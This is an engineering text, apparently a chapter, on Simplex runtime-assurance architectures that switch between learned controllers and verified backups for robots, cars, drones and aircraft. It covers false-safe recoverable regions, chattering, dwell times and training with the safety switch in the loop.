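Going from one step to five cut the worst deviation from 11.4 m to 2.3 m but did not make violations any rarer. A test that recorded only pass or fail would have missed this improvement.

All three violations at the ten-step horizon occurred in the combined mode. The two backups had none in 86 interventions at that horizon when used alone. Jäger and colleagues traced the violations to the monitor switching directly to backup B during a recovery. Switching between backups relies on the same imperfect prediction as other switching decisions, so if the robot is not quite where the monitor predicted, B can take over from a state outside its smaller region. The combined mode had passed 2,000 model-matched runs and ten Gazebo runs on a wavy route, where the largest deviation was 0.89 m.

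In a final test on an urban route, a neural network drove the robot with the horizon set to 12 steps. The robot stayed within 0.42 m of its route in three runs. The monitor intervened only three times in total, so the runs tested the network's driving more than the switch.

### The cost of switching early

A longer horizon or a larger margin makes late switches rarer, but it also makes the system switch away from the learned controller when nothing is wrong. *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025) reports this trade-off on another path-following robot. Its Simplex controller kept deviations below 0.9 m as planned, but lowered the average speed. One reason was the dwell time of 12.45 s, which kept the backup in charge for a long time after each handover.

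Allowing for more uncertainty has a similar drawback. Musau and colleagues varied how much uncertainty in the car's dynamics their monitor allowed for, while the car estimated its position from sensor data. With no uncertainty in the dynamics, the neural network controlled the car 77% of the time. With 20% uncertainty in the model's parameters, its share fell to 58%, and with 45% it fell to under 2%, because the predicted boxes had grown so large that they nearly always touched something.

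Miller and colleagues treat the balance as an optimisation problem, where the goal is to find the safe switching policy that uses the learned controller most. They show that switching at the edge of the recoverable region is safe but not always optimal. For example, the learned controller might take the plant out of the region and bring it back one step later. A monitor that enforces the region would never allow this, even though the best policy would leave the learned controller in charge throughout.

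They search for the best policy with reinforcement learning, in which a neural network learns the switching rule by trial and error. The network earns a reward of 1 for each step under the learned controller and a large penalty for entering an unsafe state. The difficulty is to make the penalty so large that no amount of reward could make up for a crash. For a plant with n states and a maximum reward r_max per step, they prove that this penalty is enough:

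r_max / (γⁿ(1 − γ)).

The discount factor γ is slightly below 1, which makes later rewards count for less. The network's total discounted reward is at most r_max/(1 − γ). If a fixed policy is going to crash a plant with n states, it does so in fewer than n steps, so dividing by γⁿ keeps the penalty larger than that total even after discounting. In their experiments, Miller and colleagues replaced n with the maximum number of steps in a run. With γ at 0.995 and runs of 400 steps, the crash penalty is about 1,485 points and the total reward is at most 200.

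They compared the trained policy with a monitor based on reachable sets on five simulated tasks, running 100 randomised trials of each. In each task, one or more vehicles had to follow a leader without hitting it.

| Task | Learned controller's share, trained policy | Learned controller's share, reachability monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Adaptive cruise control | 65% | 20% |
| Following a turning vehicle | 57% | 7% |
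| Following a turning vehicle past an obstacle | 53% | 78% |
| Aircraft following near the ground | 89% | 48% |
| Four aircraft in formation | 47% | 54% |

Neither method had a safety violation in these trials. The reachability monitor used the learned controller more in two tasks, which Miller and colleagues attribute to imperfect training of their policy. Another possible reason, based on separate measurements, is that the reachability monitor came closer to a collision in those two tasks. In the formation task its smallest time to collision was about 1 ms, compared with 212 ms for the trained policy. It also took 876 ms per decision, while the trained policy took 6 ms.

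The mathematical guarantee applies only to an optimal policy, and reinforcement learning usually finds only an approximation. Miller and colleagues therefore chose from the trained networks that had been safe in evaluation, so the evidence for safety comes from testing. A hundred trials without a failure are compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 3%.

A switching policy that lets the plant leave the recoverable region relies on the learned controller to bring the plant back. If developers retrain that controller, or it develops a fault, the switching policy may no longer be safe, and they would have to train and test the policy again.

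## States from which the backup cannot recover

Even a switch at the intended moment fails if the backup can't recover the plant from its current state. Whether this happens depends on three sets of states. The true recoverable region contains the states from which the real backup keeps the real plant safe. The claimed region contains the states that the designers classified as recoverable in their analysis, and the monitor uses it to decide when to switch. The visited states are those the learned controller takes the plant through.

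A state is false-safe if it lies in the claimed region but outside the true one. Any false-safe state is a defect in the switching logic, but it does harm only if the learned controller drives the plant into it. The opposite error, a claimed region that is too small, at worst causes nuisance activations.

On a wet road that allows only 3 m/s² of braking instead of the assumed 6 m/s², every gap between 33.3 m and 66.7 m is false-safe for a car at 20 m/s. If the monitor still switches at 33.3 m, braking over that distance removes half of the car's kinetic energy, and the car hits the obstacle at about 14.1 m/s. At a steady 20 m/s, the car enters the false-safe range 1.67 s before the monitor acts, and once it is in that range, braking can't prevent the collision.

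If the brakes deliver a deceleration of only b′ instead of the assumed b, a car that starts braking from speed v at the claimed edge of the recoverable region hits the obstacle at v√(1 − b′/b). As with switching delays, even a small error matters, since a 1% shortfall in braking means hitting the obstacle at 10% of v.

| Braking delivered | Distance needed from 20 m/s | Impact speed if braking starts at 33.3 m |
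|---|---|---|
| 6.0 m/s² (as assumed) | 33.3 m | 0 |
| 5.7 m/s² (5% less) | 35.1 m | 4.5 m/s |
| 5.4 m/s² (10% less) | 37.0 m | 6.3 m/s |
| 4.5 m/s² (25% less) | 44.4 m | 10.0 m/s |
| 3.0 m/s² (50% less) | 66.7 m | 14.1 m/s |

A learned controller that always keeps 80 m from obstacles at this speed never enters a false-safe state, even on a wet road. Engineers could drive with it for thousands of hours without discovering the defect. If they retrained the controller to drive closer to obstacles, the same monitor and backup would start to fail.

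### How designers estimate the region

The simplest estimate of the recoverable region is a Lyapunov ellipsoid. Nesti and colleagues, in *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety*, computed one for a Furuta pendulum, a rod that a motor keeps upright by swinging a horizontal arm. The state x consists of two angles and two angular velocities, and the estimated region is every state with xᵀPx < 1. An optimiser chooses the matrix P to make the ellipsoid as large as possible while keeping it inside the true region. The monitor then only has to calculate xᵀPx, which took at most 0.4 microseconds.

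An ellipsoid can't match an irregular boundary, so it usually leaves out many recoverable states. Reachability analysis fits the shape more closely. *Backup Control Barrier Function Synthesis using Sum-of-Squares Reachability* (2026) works backwards from a small set in which the backup can already keep the plant, adding states from which a controller can steer the plant into that set within its actuator limits. The method is designed to underestimate the resulting set, so if the model is correct, any error makes the set too small rather than too large.

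Designers can also simulate the backup from many states, or train a neural network to predict where it will succeed. These estimates can wrongly accept or reject a state. *Verifiable Safety Q-Filters via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability and Multiplicative Q-Networks* (2025) reports that trained networks classified areas close to a hazard as safe, and that one for a robot arm accepted hazardous joint positions. Formal verification removed these states from the safe region. But fine-tuning a conventional network to pass verification often shrank its safe region to nothing, so the researchers designed a different kind of network.

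### Why a claimed region can be too large

One cause is an actuator that reaches its limit. Take a plant whose deviation x grows according to dx/dt = x + u, where u is the controller's push. With no limit on the actuator, a backup that commands u = −2x gives dx/dt = −x, and the deviation shrinks from any starting point. If the actuator can push with a strength of at most 1, the backup can recover only from states where |x| < 1. At x = 1.5, for example, the plant drifts outward at 1.5 and the actuator can subtract only 1, so the deviation keeps growing. *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* notes that a Lyapunov ellipsoid respects such limits if the designers entered them as constraints.

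*Race to Recovery* (Ilie, Cabral and Givigi, 2026) explains that a tyre's sideways force grows as the tyre slips, peaks near the friction limit, and then falls as the tyre slides. Braking and steering also share the available grip. A backup that has to do both at once can therefore recover from a smaller set of states than separate calculations for braking and steering would suggest.

Another cause is a state variable missing from the model. An aircraft has to roll before it can turn, so a model in which the heading responds immediately overestimates how soon the backup can turn. Wheel slip had a similar effect in tests by Jäger and colleagues, where the robot's regions held only in simulations that left out slip.

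Conditions can also change after the analysis. *Neural Integral Control Barrier Functions for Agile Collision Avoidance* (2026) tested a safety filter with a learned safe set by lowering the plant's friction coefficient below the 1.0 assumed in the training data, without updating the models. On 16 test layouts at 4 m/s, the planner alone was unsafe on 3 layouts at a friction of 0.85 and on 7 at 0.70. With the filter, it was unsafe on none at 0.85 and on 1 at 0.70. The filter still helped, but 16 layouts without a failure are compatible with a true failure rate of up to 17%.

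If the obstacle moves, the region also depends on assumptions about the obstacle. The car needs 3.33 s to stop from 20 m/s. A cyclist approaching at up to 5 m/s can cover 16.7 m in that time, so the car has to start braking when the cyclist is 50 m away. The car then stops before any contact, provided that the cyclist stays below the assumed top speed. *Formal Verification of Obstacle Avoidance and Navigation of Ground Robots* (2016) calls this passive safety. The cyclist could still ride into the stationary car. A stronger requirement, passive friendly safety, also leaves the obstacle room to stop, so it needs assumptions about the obstacle's braking and reaction time. With a 1 s reaction time and 5 m/s² of braking, the cyclist needs another 7.5 m, which moves the edge of the region to 57.5 m.

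A combination of hazards can make a state unrecoverable even if the backup could handle each hazard alone. For example, an aircraft may be able to avoid an intruder only by turning left and stay out of forbidden airspace only by turning right. The state lies in the recoverable region computed for each hazard, but no single manoeuvre avoids both. *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis* (2022) examines an aircraft with one system for collision avoidance and airspace limits, another that monitors angle of attack, sideslip and speed, and a human safety pilot. It requires the first system to work within the thresholds of the other two. This requirement determines which acts first, but designers still have to show that some manoeuvre satisfies every limit.

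### Testing the backup alone

To test directly for false-safe states, engineers start the plant on or just inside the claimed edge of the recoverable region, with the backup already in control. They vary conditions the monitor can't observe, such as load, grip, wind and actuator lag, and record every run in which the plant leaves the safe set. The test involves neither the learned controller nor a switch, so a failure can't be due to switching late.

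Tests should start from states close to the edge because handovers happen there. Suppose the car's brakes are 5% weaker than assumed, so gaps between 33.3 m and 35.1 m are false-safe at 20 m/s. If testers choose gaps at random between 33.3 m and 200 m, only about 1% of runs will fail. But the monitor lets the learned controller drive until the gap shrinks to 33.3 m, so every handover at that speed will end in a collision.

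This limits what engineers can learn from an average over the whole region. *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* (2026) uses such an average, the false-safe rate, which is the fraction of states in the predicted safe set from which the plant later violates its constraints. *Bridging Model Predictive Control and Deep Learning for Scalable Reachability Analysis* (2025) verifies learned regions to a 99.9% safety rate with a permitted error probability of 10⁻¹⁶, which takes about 37,000 random runs if none fails. The remaining 0.1% could all lie at the edge of the region. *From Global to Local* (2026) samples around the boundary point nearest the plant's current state and shrinks the area it checks whenever a simulated run fails. Its guarantee also applies only to states drawn in the same way as the samples.

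Nesti and colleagues ran the edge test on their pendulum in simulation. They repeatedly sampled the ellipsoid's boundary on a grid with a spacing of 0.05, changing the model's parameters by 5% each time, and found no false-safe states. They concluded that the ellipsoid was a coarse underestimate of the true region, but noted that sampling can't give an absolute guarantee. The example car would have failed this test because its formula has no slack. If the pendulum had failed, they could have shrunk the ellipsoid by replacing the 1 in xᵀPx < 1 with a smaller number, then tested again.

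Testers have to base their parameter ranges on the conditions in which the plant will operate. Varying parameters by 5%, for example, wouldn't reveal a problem that occurs on a wet road, where braking falls by half. If the plant has many state variables, a grid of starting states becomes impractical, and testers need a search algorithm to choose them.

Testing whether a backup can recover requires a definition of recovery. In *Safe Controller Synthesis Using Lyapunov-based Barriers for Linear Hybrid Systems* (2026), the backup has to return the plant to the learned controller's operating region by a deadline, without leaving a larger safe region on the way. Ilie and colleagues require a skidding car to bring seven quantities within set limits, including its sideslip, its rate of rotation and its distance from the path. They point out that earlier studies each used a different definition,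 so the results of those studies are not comparable.

Researchers tested recovery controllers on their own from 294 simulated loss-of-control states. A controller that had first been trained to race, and had learned to drift as a result, recovered 186.8% more often than a standard path-following controller. The recoverable region depends heavily on the choice of backup. The researchers also made 179 runs with a one-tenth-scale car from three starting states. From a hard state, the racing-trained controller recovered half the time and the standard one never did. One successful run is therefore weak evidence that a state is recoverable, so testers have to make repeated runs from each state.

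Starting a test where recovery is doubtful could destroy a full-size aircraft, so test pilots expand the flight envelope gradually from conditions they already trust. *Data-Driven Hamiltonian for Direct Construction of Safe Set from Trajectory Data* (2025) turns this practice into an algorithm. The algorithm starts with a small region that a backup can keep the system inside, collects trajectories from that region, uses them to compute a larger one, and repeats.

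### Black-Box Simplex: checking each recovery as it is needed

Designers can avoid claiming a region in advance if the monitor checks a complete recovery plan at every step. Mehmood and colleagues, in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, do this with a backup that nobody has verified. The monitor always stores one sequence of commands that it has already found to be permanently safe. This means that the plant stays safe throughout the sequence, and also if it repeats the last command forever. Each step then runs as follows:

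1. The learned controller proposes a command.
2. The backup builds a sequence that starts with that command and continues with a recovery.
3. The monitor simulates the sequence, or computes its reachable states if the model includes uncertainty.
4. If the sequence is permanently safe, it replaces the stored one. If it fails the check, or the check takes too long, the monitor keeps the old sequence.
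5. The plant executes the first command of the stored sequence, and the monitor deletes that command unless it is the only one left.

When the car is 36 m from an obstacle and travelling at 20 m/s, the backup turns a proposal to hold speed into "hold for 0.1 s, then brake to a standstill", and the monitor accepts it. One period later, at 34 m, the monitor rejects the same proposal, so the car follows the stored sequence and brakes. It would also brake if a bug made the backup propose acceleration.

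The safety theorem holds whatever either controller does. It requires a permanently safe sequence at the start and a monitor that never accepts an unsafe one. The second condition depends on an accurate model of the plant. On the wet road, a monitor still set for braking at 6 m/s² would approve the same sequences, and the car would brake from 34 m and hit the obstacle at 14 m/s. Mehmood and colleagues don't consider the need for an accurate model too burdensome, since conventional proofs need one too.

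They first tested the design on simulated robots that started on a circle of radius 10 units and had to cross to the opposite side while staying more than 1.7 units apart. They made the controllers unreliable by limiting the number of optimiser iterations. With seven robots, the backup produced an unsafe sequence at step 11, and the stored sequence guided all of them to safety. With twelve, the monitor rejected proposals ten times. All the robots reached their targets, and no two came closer than 1.724 units.

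For these robots, the monitor accepted a sequence if every pair stayed far enough apart during the sequence and their straight-line paths afterwards never crossed. The second condition is not quite enough, because two robots travelling in opposite directions on parallel lines 1 unit apart can pass too close to each other even though their paths never cross. Such a pass is unlikely here because the backup steers the robots outward from the centre of the circle, but designers still have to prove that their test for the end of a sequence implies permanent safety.

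The second study used simulated F-16s, each with 16 state variables, flying at 807 feet per second towards the opposite side of a circle. The backup consisted of neural networks derived from ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for drones. The networks handle only one pair of aircraft at a time, so each aircraft followed the advice for its nearest neighbour. The monitor required a separation of 1,500 feet, and a separation below 500 feet counts as a near mid-air collision.

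| Aircraft | Closest approach with the networks alone | Closest approach with Black-Box Simplex |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 175 ft | 1,602 ft |
| 4 | 5,342 ft | 1,600 ft |
| 15 | Collision | 1,500.5 ft |

The three-aircraft result shows how a backup designed for one hazard can fail when there are two. With four aircraft, the networks were safe but diverted the aircraft much further than necessary. In a seven-aircraft test, the networks alone let aircraft come within 277 feet of each other, while Black-Box Simplex avoided collisions whether the required separation was set to 1,500, 1,000 or 500 feet.

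These runs are strong evidence that the monitor can make two unreliable controllers safe when its model is right, but they don't test the effect of model error, because the monitor predicted with the same F-16 model that served as the plant. Speed is another open problem. The simulation ran about 55 times faster than real time per aircraft on a laptop. If it handled 15 aircraft one after another, it could predict only about 7 seconds of flight in each 2-second decision period, while crossing the circle takes nearly two minutes. Overrunning checks would not make the system unsafe, but the aircraft would spend more time on stored sequences.

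### Adaptive Simplex: proofs on demand

Black-Box Simplex checks a new recovery at every step, even in states it has visited before. Maderbacher, Schupp and colleagues (2025), in *An adaptive, provable correct simplex architecture*, store the results of these checks, so the claimed region grows as the system runs. Before operation, they compute the states the plant can reach under the backup from a chosen starting set, continuing until no new ones appear. If all of these states are safe, together they form the first claimed region.

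When the learned controller proposes a command that would take the plant outside this region, the monitor tries to prove that the backup could recover from there. It draws a small box around the predicted state and computes where the backup would take every state in the box. If all the paths lead back into the known region without passing through an unsafe state, it adds them to the region and allows the command. If the proof fails, the system can try to repair the backup by searching for a short sequence of commands that leads back. If the search also fails, the backup takes over.

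In a small example, a quantity must stay between −3 and 8, and the first region runs from −1 to 2. The learned controller proposes moving to 4, the proof succeeds, and the region grows. The controller then proposes moving to 6, but from there the backup would let the quantity rise past 8. The repair adds two "down" commands for that state, and the region then extends to 6.

Maderbacher and colleagues also simulated a racing car for ten laps on simplified versions of the Spielberg and Silverstone circuits. The first lap needed many proofs, but the number per lap later settled at around 40. Larger boxes cover more states per proof but are more likely to contain one from which the backup fails. Over 15,000 control cycles, the smallest boxes led to 2,945 extensions and 123 backup interventions, while boxes four times as wide led to 803 extensions and 268 interventions.

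A proof took less than a second, and a check without a proof took about 10 ms. If a proof would take too long, the backup can take over while the proof runs, and the monitor can use the result next time. Repair was much slower, and simulating ten laps with it took 4 hours on one track and 18 hours on the other.

The remaining assumption is again that the plant model is accurate. The racing study's model is optimistic because the car can change speed instantly, and its backup relies on a command to stop. This model would class the example car as recoverable at 20 m/s only 5 m from an obstacle, although a real car needs 33.3 m to stop. The proofs are valid for the modelled car, but engineers would have to add braking distance before using the resulting region on a real one.

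If the region keeps growing after deployment, the edge that engineers tested beforehand may not be the one in use a week later. Maderbacher and colleagues recommend running the slow repair process in a simulator before deployment. If engineers also froze the region after that run, they could test the real backup by starting it from the region's final edge.

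## Chattering and the return of control to the learned controller

Once a backup has recovered the plant, the monitor has to decide when to return control to the learned controller. A return rule that is too lenient can make the system chatter, passing control back and forth many times a second, while one that is too strict may leave the backup in control permanently.

Suppose a drone's learned controller descends at 5 m/s and its backup climbs at 5 m/s. The monitor puts the backup in charge whenever the drone is below 100 m and the learned controller in charge otherwise. It checks the altitude every 0.1 s, and the drone moves 0.5 m between checks. The learned controller is in charge at 100.2 m. One check later the drone is at 99.7 m, so the backup takes over. By the next check the drone is back at 100.2 m, and the learned controller resumes. The monitor keeps switching ten times a second,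 and the drone stays within half a metre of 100 m.

Now suppose the drone has to reach 120 m before the learned controller can resume. The backup takes 4 s to climb the extra 20 m, and the learned controller takes 4 s to descend it. The monitor switches once every 4 s, a fortieth of the earlier rate, which reduces wear on the actuators. But the drone still keeps moving between 100 m and 120 m until its battery runs out. Separating the two thresholds slows the switching, but the cycle ends only if the learned controller changes its behavior.

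### What counts as chattering

Several other problems can look like chattering in a test log, and each needs a different repair.

| Pattern | Which controller is in charge | Did safety require the handovers? | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chattering | Alternates, with very short stays | Often the first, but the return rule causes the rest | Change the return rule |
| Nuisance activation | The backup takes over, perhaps only once | No | Correct the trigger |
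| Repeated justified interventions | Alternates, with a full recovery each time | Yes | Improve the learned controller |
| Oscillation within one controller | Stays the same | There are no handovers | Retune that controller |

Jäger and colleagues recorded a nuisance activation on their wheeled robot that lasted a single 50 ms period. The route-planning software had replaced the path and left a jump in its curvature. A test that counted every very short activation as chattering would have misclassified this one.

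The number of handovers can also be misleading. On the gentlest of three circular routes, with a ten-step prediction horizon, the monitor intervened 28 times with one backup and 25 times with the other, although the researchers injected only 5 to 10 faults in each case. The interventions lasted 3 to 4 s on average, so this wasn't chattering. Either some faults caused several handovers or some handovers were nuisance activations.

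The share of time the backup spends in control is also a poor measure of chattering. A share of 10% in a 100-second run could be one 10-second recovery or a hundred separate periods of 0.1 seconds each, so testers need to know when each switch occurred to tell them apart.

Zahn, Patterson and colleagues, in *Flight Test Evaluation of Automation-Induced Oscillations*, describe oscillations caused by how NASA's software commanded the flight path, not by switching between a learned controller and a backup. NASA flew two highly automated Sikorsky helicopters between August 2022 and October 2023. The software used a runtime assurance framework with several monitors, so an observer might easily have blamed the switching, but only one monitor was active at a time.

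Pilots felt one oscillation as a side-to-side ratcheting at about 1 Hz. The helicopter's flight software was designed to receive each trajectory once, but NASA's software trimmed off the part already flown and re-sent the rest several times a second. The trajectory points were 3 s apart. Each time NASA's software dropped one, the first target jumped from just in front of the helicopter to 3 s ahead, and in a turn or climb the helicopter jerked sideways. Engineers fixed this by calculating a new first point that always stayed about 3 s ahead.

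The other oscillation was in pitch. The software varied the helicopter's speed to keep it on schedule, but in headwinds the aircraft reached its airspeed limits. The speed controller's running total of past errors also grew too large, a fault known as integrator windup. The target speed swung by 50 to 100 knots several times a second. On one flight the nose pitched as far as 10° up and 9° down before the pilot disengaged the automation. The engineers removed the running total and retuned the controller. A stricter return rule would not have helped with either oscillation.

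### A return rule that is never met

The braking car fails in the opposite way to the drone, by never returning control to the learned controller. Its recovery margin stays constant under full braking, so a car that starts braking with a margin of 0.7 m cannot reach the 5 m that the return rule requires.

A test on a car with good brakes could miss a case in which the monitor never returns control to the learned controller. Suppose the monitor returns control when the margin reaches 5 m, and it assumes the brakes deliver 6 m/s² when they actually deliver 7 m/s². If the car starts to brake from 20 m/s at a gap of 34 m, its margin grows as it slows and reaches 5 m at a speed of 6 m/s, so the monitor returns control. If the brakes deliver 6.8 m/s² instead, the car stops with a margin of 4.6 m and stays parked because the margin never reaches 5 m.

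One remedy is to require less margin at lower speeds, as SOTER's φ_safer set does. Another is to use a backup that does more than stop. The rover in *Neural Simplex Architecture* has a backup that brakes to a halt, picks a safe heading at random, turns and drives off. With the values used in the experiments, the learned controller resumes once the sensors show at least 0.81 m of clearance in every direction. That is 0.4 m more than the forward switch requires at top speed, so the learned controller gets at least four 0.1 s steps before the next handover.

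Early Simplex systems avoided the problem by disabling a learned controller once it issued an unrecoverable command. It stayed disabled until someone re-enabled it. Similarly, after the rover in *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* makes a safety stop close to an obstacle, a human operator has to acknowledge the stop before the neural network can drive again. This prevents an endless cycle, but only where an operator is available.

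Neural Simplex also offers an automatic rule based on prediction. The monitor simulates the plant under the learned controller for a set time and returns control only if this would not trigger the backup in that time. With a 5-second prediction, the example drone would have to climb to 125 m before the learned controller could descend for 5 s without triggering the backup. If the learned controller would now fly level instead, it could resume control at a much lower altitude. Unlike a fixed threshold, the rule therefore adapts to the learned controller's behaviour. But if the learned controller would still descend, the drone keeps cycling, now with a switch every 5 s.

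The Neural Simplex paper states that the choice of return rule doesn't affect safety, provided control never returns in a state where the forward check would immediately trigger another switch. A poor prediction would then cause extra switches but no accident, though only if switching is itself harmless.

### When switching endangers the plant

The induction proof for Simplex doesn't limit the number of switches. If its premises hold, the system stays in the recoverable region whether it switches ten times a second or once an hour. Chattering becomes dangerous when it makes one of those premises false.

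Chattering can make the backup controller ineffective when actuators are slow. Suppose a car's brakes take 0.2 s to respond, and control switches between the learned controller and the backup every 0.1 s. Each braking command ends before the brakes respond. The log would show the backup in charge half the time, yet the car would hardly slow down. A proof that assumes the brakes respond instantly does not cover this case.

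Many controllers keep a running total of past errors, as NASA's speed controller did, and this total can also cause problems when the learned controller regains control. Suppose the drone's learned controller is aiming for an altitude of 60 m and adds 0.05 m/s to its descent rate for each metre of error that lasts a second. While the backup climbs from 100 m to 120 m, the error averages 50 m for 4 s. If the total keeps growing during the climb, the learned controller resumes with an extra 10 m/s of descent. The drone now falls 1.5 m between checks, so a monitor that allows for only 0.5 m will switch late.

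Engineers can freeze the total while the backup is active, or set it so that the learned controller's first command matches the backup's last. Clearing the total can also cause trouble, because it may hold useful information, such as the correction for a steady wind. Flight tests have found faults of this kind.

Even without memory or delay, two controllers that are each stable can be unstable in combination. In a standard example, a 1 kg mass has to come to rest at a target. Both controllers pull it back like a spring and resist its motion slightly, with a force of

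−kx − 0.1v,

where x is the distance from the target and v is the velocity. The gentle controller has k = 1 and the stiff one has k = 4. Under either controller alone, the mass swings back and forth less and less until it settles.

If the gentle controller acts whenever the mass is moving away from the target, and the stiff one whenever it is moving back, the mass goes out further and comes back faster each time. A mass that leaves the target at 1 m/s travels 0.93 m against the gentle pull, and the stiff pull returns it at 1.78 m/s. After ten passes through the target, its speed has grown more than 300-fold.

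The two controllers in this example switch only about once every 1.2 s, so the harm comes from the timing of the switches rather than their rate. If the controllers alternated at equal intervals of a few milliseconds, regardless of the mass's position, the mass would behave as if held by a single spring of intermediate stiffness and would settle. Testers who look only for rapid switching would miss this dangerous pattern.

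### Hysteresis, dwell time and common Lyapunov functions

Hysteresis makes the condition for return stricter than the condition for handover, as in the drone's 100 m and 120 m thresholds. Nesti and colleagues used it on their physical Furuta pendulum. The monitor hands control to the backup when an instability index reaches 1, at the edge of the claimed region, and returns it when the index falls below 0.1, a threshold they chose by experiment. The index grows with the square of the deviation, so the deviation has to shrink to about a third of its value at the edge. When they pushed the pendulum hard, the backup brought it back and the neural network resumed control.

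The gap between the thresholds has to be larger than the sensor noise. If an altimeter can be wrong by 2 m in either direction, a gap of less than 4 m could still allow chattering while the drone hovers. A larger gap keeps the backup in control for longer. Hysteresis may make little difference if the backup already brings the plant well inside the region, and Jäger and colleagues found no systematic effect from varying it.

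A dwell time is a minimum period for which a controller must stay in charge. According to the textbook *Adaptive Control* (2024), some dwell time always makes the switched system stable if the system is linear and every controller is stable on its own. For the mass on a spring, for example, two successive switches can at most quadruple the energy, and the damping takes about 14 s to reduce it to a quarter. The energy therefore can't build up if the switches are on average more than about 7 s apart.

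In general, the average time between switches has to exceed

ln ν / γ,

where ν is the largest factor by which a switch can raise an energy-like measure and γ is the rate at which the controllers reduce it. For the mass, ν is 2 when averaged over the two directions of switching, and γ is 0.1 per second, which gives 6.9 s. *A Control-Theoretic Foundation for Agentic Systems* (2026) applies the formula to a simulated system and obtains 1.30 s. Delay lowers the effective value of γ, so a system with slower responses also needs longer gaps between switches. In the simulations, the two effects used up the same stability margin.

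Because the formula concerns the average time between switches, some switches can follow each other quickly if others are far enough apart. *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* notes this but uses a simpler rule, under which the backup keeps control for a fixed 12.45 s after each handover, which reduces speed somewhat.

Only the backup controller can safely have a minimum time in control. If a car moving at 20 m/s had to keep its learned controller in charge for at least 1 s after each switch back to it, the car could travel 20 m towards an obstacle before the backup was allowed to act.

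The textbook theorem also assumes that every controller is stable, and nobody has shown this for the learned one. *Verifying Switched System Stability With Logic* (2021) covers systems that mix stable and unstable controllers by setting a minimum time for each stay in a stable controller and a maximum time for each stay in an unstable one. Suppose the learned controller can raise the energy measure at a rate of 0.2 per second and the backup lowers it at 0.1 per second. The backup must then run for more than 2 s for every second the learned controller has run. Engineers can use this rule only if they know how quickly the learned controller could raise the energy measure.

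The system doesn't need to wait between switches if its controllers share a common Lyapunov function, an energy-like function that falls whichever controller is in charge. No sequence of switches can make this function rise. *Stability of Switched Linear Systems under Dwell Time Switching* (2014) cites the result that a linear system with a common quadratic Lyapunov function is stable under arbitrary switching. Not every system has such a function. The mass on a spring has none, because one pattern of switching makes it unstable.

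Jäger and colleagues argue that their return rule makes dwell times unnecessary. The rule returns control to the learned controller once the robot is inside an ellipsoid where, they say, a common Lyapunov function guarantees stability under arbitrary switching. But they computed that function for the backup and verified that it decreases for every path curvature in their range, without showing that it decreases under the learned controller. The argument supports switching between path curvatures while the backup drives, but not switching between the backup and an arbitrary neural network. The robot still relies on the forward check and hysteresis when it switches between controllers.

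Their rule for switching between two backups is better justified, because it ensures that the switching ends. During a recovery, the monitor may switch only to a backup with a shorter worst-case recovery time, and there are finitely many backups. A Simplex system can't apply the same rule to the learned controller, because control must be able to pass from the learned controller to a backup and back again.

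The two controllers may also drive the plant toward different resting points, as the drone's do, so the plant cannot settle while they alternate. *Sufficient Stability Conditions for a Class of Switched Systems* (2023) calculates a bounded set that the plant cannot leave, however fast the switching. The method required no minimum average dwell time in an example with three resting points, where an earlier method had required one. If such a set lies inside the safe set, the plant stays safe even while it chatters, although the actuators still wear.

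### Training with the switch in the loop

Training can stop a learned controller from returning to the boundary every time it regains control, which none of these remedies does. In Neural Simplex, the learned controller keeps generating commands while the backup is in control. The system simulates each command for one step, penalises those that would have triggered a handover, and retrains the network before it resumes control.

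Control passed to the backup in 456 of the rover's 10,000 runs, and the network received about 71,000 updates while the backup was in charge. The researchers then tested the original and retrained networks without the backup from 1,000 starting positions. The retrained network would have triggered a handover in 8 runs, compared with 100 for the original, and it reached its target in 970 runs, compared with 865. Another 3 million samples of ordinary training helped less than the 71,000 updates.

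The penalty matters because a network that trains behind an override may never get data on the results of its own mistakes. The Neural Simplex researchers trained some networks to balance a pendulum while replacing each unrecoverable command with the backup's, both on the plant and in the training data. When tested without the backup, these networks issued an unrecoverable command in all 1,000 runs, on average after about 15 of the 500 steps. Networks that trained on their own commands, with penalties for the unrecoverable ones, completed all 1,000 runs.

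To study this dependence, Hamilton, Dunlap and colleagues trained 880 controllers under different conditions and tested them with the override on and off (*Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance*, 2022). They call a controller dependent if its performance drops significantly when the override is off. The table gives average success rates for one training algorithm, PPO, with a Simplex monitor that simulates the backup.

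| Task | Penalty for triggering the override | Success with override | Success without override |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | No | 100% | 100% |
| Pendulum | Yes | 100% | 100% |
| Spacecraft docking, 2D | No | 92% | 34% |
| Spacecraft docking, 2D | Yes | 73% | 46% |
| Spacecraft docking, 3D | No | 50% | 44% |
| Spacecraft docking, 3D | Yes | 89% | 92% |

Dependence formed with some random seeds and not others, even under identical settings. A penalty made it less likely but did not eliminate it, and in 2D docking the penalty also reduced success with the override on. Simplex overrides with a precomputed region worked best for training. Hamilton and colleagues attribute Simplex's advantage over filters to its later intervention, which gives the network more freedom to explore.

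More recent work treats the learned controller and the override as one unit. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) proves that a controller trained and deployed with the same safety filter can eventually perform as well as one trained to account for the safety constraints. *FAITH* (2026) leaves safety out of the controller's reward and lets the controller adapt to the filter's corrections. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning with a Predictive Safety Filter for Motion Planning* (2025), a filter heavily corrected a drifting car early in training and made fewer corrections later.

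On this view, dependence need not be a defect, because the controller never operates without the override. But *Turning Safety into Competence* (2026), a paper on training robots to avoid unnecessary overrides, describes using the same filter in training and deployment as critical. If engineers move a switching threshold after a stress test, they change the system the controller learned to work with, so they need to repeat the test even if the new threshold is more cautious. Dependence also makes faults in the switch more serious, because the controller offers little protection of its own when the switch fails.

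Haroon, Rodríguez-Seda and colleagues (2026), in *Learning When to Act*, trained controllers that choose both a command and how long to hold it. A backup took over for the shortest available interval whenever a one-step prediction crossed a safety threshold, and training penalized the controller each time. Controllers trained without the backup and its penalty held their commands for less time, updating 1.27 to 1.84 times as often. Training with the backup therefore improved performance here, although the comparison doesn't separate the backup's effect from the penalty's.

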